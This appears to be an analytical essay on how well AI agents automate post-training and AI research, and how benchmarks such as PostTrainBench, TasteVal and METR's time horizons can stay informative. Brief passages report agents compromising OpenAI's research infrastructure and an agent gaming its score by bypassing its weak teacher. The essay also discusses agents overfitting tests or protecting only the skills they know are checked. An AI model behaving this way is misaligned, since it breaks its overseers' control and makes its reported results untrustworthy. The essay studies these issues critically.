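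Deciding is especially hard when no test exists. *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models* (Lambert, 2026) lists questions that published research has barely explored, including how to give a model a personality and how that personality affects safety and trust. A developer who wants a model to be frank without being rude has to invent a way to measure this, then check that a higher score means better behaviour. Lambert also notes that when a program can't check the answers, reinforcement learning relies heavily on other language models as graders. The developer then has to check the graders as well.

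A modern frontier model also takes far more hardware, which Clark puts at tens to hundreds of thousands of chips. Engineers have to split the model among many machines and recover when one fails, and mistakes become expensive. The agent in the Gemma run spent 5 hours and 43 minutes on a training job that could never have finished in time, which wasted about $14 to $17 of GPU rental. On 10,000 GPUs, the same mistake would cost more than $140,000.

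A single training task can also take hours. Lambert shows figures from one day of a production run at Microsoft AI, where the median attempt took 7 minutes for mathematics and science but 93 minutes and 249 turns for software engineering. An agent with a ten-hour limit would have time for only six software engineering attempts of that length in a row, although a laboratory runs many in parallel.

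Developers also have to keep the training process secure. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company shut down the service that training ran on, restored it with tighter restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. According to Lambert, OpenAI's monitoring of models' reasoning now adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

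The recent practice of distilling several specialist models into one brings laboratory work closer to PostTrainBench. Lambert traces this recipe to Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash and lists DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra among the later models built this way. Training a specialist is much like a PostTrainBench task, so an agent that does it well could take over a real part of the pipeline. The agent would still have to combine the specialists without losing what each had learned, which none of the 28 tasks requires.

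### How people interpret the scores

Clark's interpretation is the boldest. In May 2026, he put the chance of AI research and development without human involvement by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, meaning a system that could plausibly build its own successor. He bases this estimate on many results, including PostTrainBench and tests of programming, reproducing papers and speeding up training code. He accepts that every benchmark has flaws and relies on the trend they share. He also cites METR's estimates that the length of tasks AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate rose from about 30 seconds of human working time in 2022 to about 12 hours in early 2026.

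Clark also argues that most AI research is routine. Researchers usually take a system that works, enlarge part of it, see what breaks and fix it, or they repeat an experiment with different settings. Ideas on the scale of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, are rare. If routine work drives most progress, AI systems could advance the field without much creativity, though more slowly than if they also had original ideas. The Gemma run fits this description well, since the agent spent nearly all of it on routine engineering and still produced a much better model.

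Progress since May has been at least as fast as Clark's argument requires. He wrote that agents achieved about half of the improvement that human developers did, and by November Claude Opus 5.5 had closed 89% of the gap on the six tests left after BFCL's removal. But his many benchmarks are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because nearly all of them are scored automatically, and another such result adds little information about tasks for which nobody has defined success. Clark says it isn't yet clear how much of AI research, as distinct from engineering, AI can automate. His 60% is a personal judgement rather than the result of a formal model.

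Rank and colleagues draw the more limited conclusion that targeted training can outperform broad training on a narrow measure. They don't think the wins imply that agents can replicate the whole process that produces a versatile assistant. In March, they also said that full automation of post-training was out of reach for now, partly because the best agent was still so far behind the official models. That part of their argument quickly became outdated, as they warned it might. The distinction between narrow and broad training still holds, because even a perfect total score would come from 28 separate models, each trained for a single target.

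They also take the narrow successes seriously, arguing that partial automation could already speed up progress considerably in areas with clear tests. That is a reason to develop good oversight before agents can automate the rest of the work.

A narrow model is enough for some purposes. Lambert expects efficient models for specialised fields to become a core product of companies that work with open models. Clark expects agents to pick an open model, adapt it to one objective and produce what he calls "ephemeral, custom AI systems". One PostTrainBench run with Claude Opus 4.6 already costs only $21 to $27 in model fees and up to $30 for the GPU. If the agent uses LoRA, the customer can keep a single copy of the base model and switch between small sets of added weights for different jobs.

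This seems the best-supported use of the results, since it requires no forecast about automated research. The system built by Du and colleagues also beat the official Qwen3-4B on seven of 13 specialised tests. The main difficulty is that a company with an unusual task has to write its own test script, whereas PostTrainBench supplies one. If the company's script doesn't check how the model handles requests it can't fulfil, the agent probably won't train the model to handle them either.

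### A research problem with a clear score

A study at Anthropic tested agents on research that goes beyond ordinary fine-tuning. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had agents work on an open problem in AI safety: how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In the experimental version, a weak model takes the place of the human supervisor and labels the training data for a stronger model. The score is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

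PGR = (strong model's score − weak model's score) / (strong model's score with correct labels − weak model's score)

A PGR of 0 means the strong model is no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct labels. The formula has the same structure as the gap closed in PostTrainBench. The strong model was Qwen3-4B-Base, which is also one of PostTrainBench's target models. Its main task was to judge which of two chat answers was better.

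Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing their findings on a forum, and reached 0.97. This work took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000.

The agents had far more working time than the humans, weren't restricted to published methods and could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the 0.97 probably includes some fitting to the test. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports cleaner evidence from tests of the agents' methods on other tasks. The best method reached 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in programming, which was still twice the human result. Another reached 0.75 in mathematics but made performance worse in programming.

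Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The method improved performance by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method, but the more detailed account identifies it as one that had reached a PGR of 0.78. It relied on the strong model's own preferences between two answers. Those preferences were too weak on the production data to correct the labels. The team tried only one simple way of reading the preferences, so a better attempt might succeed. But they also observe that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they were developed on.

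The 0.97 also overstates what the agents did on their own. People gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. With these directions, the agents recovered more than four times as much of the gap as the researchers had. Without them, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and recovered a little under three times as much. Staff also had to disqualify some results. For example, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it ignored the weak teacher.

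Anthropic chose this problem because its single objective score makes it unusually well suited to automation. The company says the result does not mean current models are general-purpose alignment scientists. The study does strengthen Clark's case that agents can invent methods as well as apply them. It is also a direct example of the limit Rank and colleagues warned about, since a method that had recovered 78% of the gap on small models did not measurably help a large one. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck in alignment research to move from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can optimise without overfitting.

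### Research tasks inside OpenAI

Data from a working laboratory avoid some problems of benchmarks because staff choose the tasks for their own purposes. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimated how often coding agents complete research tasks on their own. Between March and October, the estimated rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

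The rates vary widely by type of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI's summary with figures that two news articles took from the same report: TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and, on the Russian site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The categories vary in breadth and may overlap.

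| Type of work | Completed by agents alone |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for systems that run finished models | 25% |

Every PostTrainBench task requires launching a training run, yet OpenAI's agents do this without help only about a third of the time. The company's runs are presumably much larger and depend on internal software that no model has seen in public code. The agents also have a low success rate at building the environments in which models are trained and tested. PostTrainBench and the weak-to-strong study provide those environments to the agent.

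The upward trend may overstate the agents' improvement. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. If researchers learned not to hand over unsuitable tasks, the success rate would rise even with the same model. The trend could also understate their improvement, since researchers may give better agents harder work.

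A success rate of 46% also saves less than 46% of a researcher's time, because someone has to check the work. TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that need substantial correction. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, and handing it to an agent and checking the result takes half an hour. If a failed attempt is worthless, the expected human time at a 46% success rate is 0.5 + 0.54 × 3, or about 2.1 hours. At 79% it falls to 1.1 hours. At 25% it is 2.75 hours, only 15 minutes less than doing the task without the agent.

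Infobae nevertheless reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI has also classified GPT-6.2 Astra as its first publicly released model to reach the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement in its safety framework.

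The ideas still come mostly from people. When OpenAI asked about the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, its post-training researchers credited every one to a person. Some of its pretraining researchers said they developed ideas for the newer model in conversation with Codex, and one credited Codex with key insights. By this account, agents carry out the work in post-training, the phase PostTrainBench covers, but people still decide what to try.

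*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested that missing part more directly. Agents received the research questions from two unpublished AI papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars to answer them. The original authors reviewed the agents' two papers and rejected both. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after trying them on poor or synthetic data. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within a day and finished with more than half of their API budget unspent, much like PostTrainBench agents that stop early and refine their first method.

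Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. The study's leaders are also known for doubting forecasts of explosive AI progress, though they acknowledge this and tried to offset it by recruiting people who disagree with them. Still, the study is the only experiment here in which the agents had to judge for themselves whether a line of research was worth pursuing, and they failed at it.

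### Why the remaining human work limits the speed-up

As an invented example, suppose a post-training project takes 100 days. The team spends 60 days preparing data, writing code and running small experiments, 25 days deciding what the model should do and designing tests for it, and 15 days waiting for large training runs. If agents do the data preparation, coding and small experiments 100 times as fast, that work takes 0.6 days instead of 60. The project still takes 40.6 days, so the whole project is only about 2.5 times as fast.

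Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If agents speed up a share p of the work by a factor s, then

total speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

Here p is 0.6 and s is 100. Even infinitely fast agents would bring the speed-up only to 2.5, because the other 40 days remain. Extending the agents' work to more of the project helps much more than making them faster:

| Work that agents do 100 times as fast | Length of project | Total speed-up |
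|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 days | 1 |
| Data, code and small experiments | 40.6 days | 2.5 |
| The same, plus half of the deciding and test design | 28.2 days | 3.5 |
| Everything except waiting for large runs | 15.9 days | 6.3 |

A perfect PostTrainBench score would correspond roughly to the second row. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues use this argument against forecasts of explosive progress, and add that removing one bottleneck may expose others that nobody has noticed. OpenAI likewise expects its researchers to spend more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and expects those tasks and computing power to be the main limits on progress.

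Its staff may already feel the shortage of computing power. In a survey of 101 research employees, the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's headcount, but only 30% of its computing power, to keep the best coding agents for three months. These answers suggest that respondents valued computing power more than headcount.

The formula treats the amount of human work as fixed, so its estimates are too pessimistic in some cases. Running many experiments can replace some judgement. Anthropic suggests that agents without a good sense of which ideas will work could compensate by trying very many, as agents did in the weak-to-strong study. That works only if each trial uses few resources and has a reliable score. The human share can also shrink as agents improve, and one pretraining researcher at OpenAI had no confidence that people's advantage in choosing ideas would last long.

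So far, measured AI progress has sped up much less than agents' work has grown. According to iXBT, agents' work per OpenAI researcher rose from half a working day per day to 5.7, an elevenfold increase, which Infobae dates from May to October. OpenAI's internal index of model capabilities has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, which is 17% faster than the 14 points a year in Epoch AI's index since late 2024, though the two indices use different mixes of tests. Most of the period also came before the surge in agent use, so any larger effect might not be visible yet.

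## How can these benchmarks be kept informative?

Harder tests would separate the leading agents on PostTrainBench again, but even a perfect total score would not show that an agent could train one model for many uses. Benchmark developers can also hide the test questions, score one model on many skills, allow more computing power, or test human experts. Most of these changes cost money, and all make new scores harder to compare with old ones.

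### New tests and new target models

In March 2026, Rank and colleagues planned to replace tests as they saturated and to bring in newer base models. By version 1.2 they had dropped BFCL, but they hadn't replaced any test or target model. GSM8K is the obvious test to drop next because it no longer separates the leading agents. A harder mathematics test would separate them again, at least for a while.

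Harder questions are also harder to check. One question in Humanity's Last Exam, a test written by experts, is which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002. The listed answer is oganesson. Lambert objects that oganesson is probably a solid, probably reacts with other elements, and has only existed as a few atoms made in laboratories. He says errors in answer keys are common enough that most tests saturate at 90% to 95%. A replacement test can therefore have a lower ceiling than the original unless someone pays experts to check the answers.

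New target models would stop agents from relying on recipes that others have worked out for Qwen3-4B. But a base model pretrained after early 2025 may have seen the AIME 2025 problems and their answers, so a new target model often needs a new test too. Du and colleagues changed both the model and the test in their experiment with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

### Hidden questions

A PostTrainBench agent can try every version of its model on the real test and submit the best one. To prevent this, the benchmark's developers could give the agent one set of questions for development and score the final model on another set that the agent can't query. AutoDataBench already includes hidden tests in its final evaluation.

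Splitting the existing tests between development and final scoring would make them noisier. With half of GPQA's 448 questions, the standard error at 30% accuracy would rise from 2.2 points to 3.1. AIME has only 30 problems, so using all of AIME 2025 for development and a later exam for the final score would make more sense. But an agent with unrestricted internet access could find the later exam online, so a properly hidden test needs unpublished questions.

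METR, the group behind RE-Bench, keeps private about 85% of the tasks it uses to estimate models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. In March, METR (2026) redid the estimates without the public tasks. Most horizons hardly changed, but that of Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, because the model had done very well on the public RE-Bench tasks. METR thinks those scores were legitimate, so a model that does better on public tasks hasn't necessarily seen the answers. The main drawback of private tasks is that outsiders can't check them for mistakes.

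### One model for several skills

PostTrainBench could require a single trained version of each target model and score it on all the tests, as Curation-Bench already does for its image model. This would make the comparison with the official instruct models fairer.

The change would also save money, because an agent would make four runs instead of 28. Alternatively, the agent could spend 70 hours on each target model and use the same 280 GPU hours as in version 1. But the total score would depend more on luck, because one crash or disqualification would remove a quarter of the results.

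*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of AI research skill, publishes an unused task that shows what this kind of scoring requires. The agent selects 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion tokens of raw web pages in nine languages. A fixed script trains one small model on the selection, and the score is the model's average loss across the languages, weighted equally. The pool contains 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin but only 12 million of Zulu. An equal split would give each language about 55.5 million tokens, so the Zulu text would have to appear between four and five times, and each repetition uses tokens that could have gone to another language.

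Another option is to keep the single target but subtract points for damage elsewhere:

score = gap closed on the target − λ × average loss on the other tests

where λ sets how much the damage counts. The extra testing would cost little more than $100 per pass, but the penalty would hardly ever apply. With the usual prompt, the base models score below 2% on AIME, BFCL and ArenaHard-Writing, so they have almost nothing to lose there.

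The penalty would work better if the agent started from an official instruct model and had to improve one skill without harming the rest. The developers could then also check whether the model still refused dangerous requests. They would have to keep some of these checks secret, or the agent could protect only the skills it knew they would test.

### Larger budgets and models

A limit of 1,000 GPU hours per pair of model and benchmark would give a much better measure of what an agent could achieve with reinforcement learning, but running all 28 original pairs would cost $70,000 to $84,000, excluding the agent's fees. Testing the four target models only on AIME, where the lack of computing power probably matters most, would cost $10,000 to $12,000.

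Rank and colleagues dropped 20-hour runs because their agents stopped early, but newer agents seem to make better use of long runs. On TasteVal, where a run can use 40 GPU hours, 43% of Claude Fable 5.1's runs still improved after the 30th hour, compared with 21% of GPT-5's. The 20-hour limit would be worth trying again.

However, a longer time limit makes old and new scores hard to compare. Lambert reports that the same model, GPT-5.2, scored 6 to 15 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2, a test of work in a computer terminal, when it had three to five times as long.

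Using larger target models would test whether an agent's methods still work at a more realistic scale. RSIBench-Data already uses a larger model, but only for SFT with LoRA.

### Experts with the same ten hours

Testing skilled engineers under the agents' conditions would take 280 hours of work per pass. At $119 an hour, the rate Jaffe and Sherburn use for experts' pay, one pass would cost about $33,000 and three would cost about $100,000. A smaller study with only Qwen3-4B and the original seven tests would cost about $8,300 per pass.

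The study would also need a rule about AI assistance. Engineers now use coding agents for much of this work, so engineers working without them would be a somewhat artificial baseline. It might be better to compare an agent working alone with the same agent directed by an engineer, because the difference would measure how much human judgement still adds.

In RE-Bench, whether agents or humans did better depended on the time limit, so a single ten-hour baseline would not show how agents compare with engineers over a week. TasteVal has since given experts much more time, with the same computing budget as the models.

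### TasteVal and efficiency

TasteVal measures how much computing power a researcher needs to reach a given result, as well as how good the final result is. Its eight open-ended tasks include choosing pretraining data, fine-tuning models, predicting human preferences and making models resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret and designed them so that the best possible score is far above an expert's.

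One benchmark is designed to test the choice of experiments separately from coding skill. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes each experiment in words but can't write or run the code. A fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, carries out the experiment on one H100 and reports the result. The Researcher then designs the next experiment. It sees scores on a validation set, but its final score comes from a hidden test set. A run ends after 40 hours of GPU use or 120 hours of elapsed time.

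Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts had the same coding agent and the same budgets. They could spend 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field beforehand, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

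The main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = GPU hours the expert needs to reach a score / GPU hours the model needs to reach the same score

The comparison uses the final score of whichever run did worse, and counts that run's whole budget. If the expert finishes its 40 hours with a score that the model reached after 20, the multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the model finishes its 40 hours with a score that the expert passed after 10, the multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25.

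Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, so it used experimental computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempts. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, had a multiplier of 0.07. The 95% interval for Opus 5.5 is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mostly because results differ between tasks. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, but leaving that task out for the experts too makes almost no difference. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert.

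How fast the models appear to be improving depends heavily on the measure. The best models' compute multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The rates can differ this much because late improvements usually take far more computing time than early ones, so a slightly better researcher can save many hours. The three-month figure therefore doesn't measure how fast AI research results are improving.

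Measuring efficiency doesn't automatically remove the ceiling either. Once a model beats the expert's best score, the plain multiplier depends only on how quickly it did so, and further gains in score don't change it. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the newest models with Claude Opus 5.0 and convert the result into expert units.

PostTrainBench could borrow the idea for its saturated tests. If two agents both bring Qwen3-4B to 90% on GSM8K, the one that needs two hours is more useful than the one that needs nine. The developers could save each agent's current model every hour and test it afterwards. At 15 minutes a test, this would add at most 2.5 GPU hours to a ten-hour run.

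The compute multiplier counts only the GPU time spent on experiments, so a model can improve it by thinking for longer. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments, its multiplier rose by a factor of about 1.4, though this could be chance, and the run cost 53% more. In July, METR proposed a measure that covers all the costs, called the "expenditure horizon". The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes it as the budget at which people and an agent achieve the same improvement. The agent is the cheaper choice only below that budget.

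METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, where it estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The six models it tested had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. These figures are rough because METR based the human cost on interviews with two contributors and an AI model's estimates.

### What TasteVal leaves out

TasteVal gives the Researcher a problem and a quick, reliable score. Jaffe and Sherburn removed the score in special versions of four tasks, where the Researcher was told only that a hidden measure existed. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop could be chance, and the experts it was compared with had seen their scores. In almost every run, Opus 5.0 built its own test, often from public data that resembled what it expected the hidden data to be. A company's researchers have to do something similar when nobody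 has defined success for them.

None of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a truly new component. The models mostly tuned or combined known methods. But the experts' submissions contained nothing entirely new either, so the result may reflect the tasks or the 40-hour budget more than a weakness of the models. The models showed a clearer weakness in judging results. The strongest experts began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any gain smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

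TasteVal also does not test whether a model can choose a problem worth solving. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested part of that skill by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers agreed with each other on an estimated 77%, even after discussing their differences and dropping the pairs they felt unsure about. The useful range of scores on questions like these is therefore only 27 points, and the standard error with 92 pairs is about 5 points.

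### METR's longer and less checkable tasks

METR's latest tests include tasks that a program can mark and tasks that need human judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025. The figure now doubles about every 3.6 months. On the coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

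Models are improving on the hard-to-score tasks too, but they are further behind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. It also reports that models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. The first result matters more for post-training, because deciding what to test is part of the job, and agents in PostTrainBench don't have to do it.

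Measurement is getting harder partly because METR is running out of tasks that models fail. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs both tasks a model can do and tasks it can't to estimate the model's ability. Claude Opus 4.6 solved several of the hardest tasks in the old collection. METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

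Harder tasks don't fully solve this, because METR also needs to know how long they take people. ErnestScribbler (2026) points out in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* that METR averages the successful human attempts and treats the result as exact. Accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time changes by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Jaffe and Sherburn are likewise more confident in their trend than in any single model's multiplier.

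Scoring method matters too. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents do substantially worse when their work is scored as a whole rather than by an automatic check. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that mechanical scoring favours neat tasks over the messy ones that make up real work. OpenAI's data partly support him. In October, agents working alone still completed fewer than half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks, so their time horizon on that work was probably under four hours, far below the 27 hours on METR's chart. This doesn't make the chart wrong, but its figure shouldn't be read as the length of an ordinary research assignment that an agent can take over.

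### A stable test or a changing one

Harder tests keep a benchmark useful for ranking new agents, but they make progress difficult to track over time. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* noted in 2025 that researchers kept replacing saturated tests with harder ones whose scores weren't comparable, so nobody could draw a long-term trend. METR addressed this by putting tasks from different tests on one scale, the time they take a person.

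Even that scale shifts when the tasks change. METR (2026) measured older models again after updating its task collection in January. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2024 dropped from 109 days to 89, so progress looked faster although the models had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

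Removing BFCL from PostTrainBench was easier, because anyone with the separate test scores can recalculate the old totals without it. Recalculation doesn't work for a new test or target model. The developers would have to run some of the old agents again before the companies withdraw the old models. Running three agents with three passes each would cost roughly $12,000 to $14,000 at Claude Opus 4.6's prices.

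I think the best compromise is to keep a small part of PostTrainBench fixed and replace the rest about once a year. AIME and GPQA with the present target models would suit the fixed part, since agents are still clearly behind the official versions of those models on both. Developers will presumably train their agents for the fixed part, so its scores will gradually become less trustworthy. If agents keep improving on it but not on each year's new, unpublished questions, they have probably learned to do well on the fixed tests without getting better at post-training in general.
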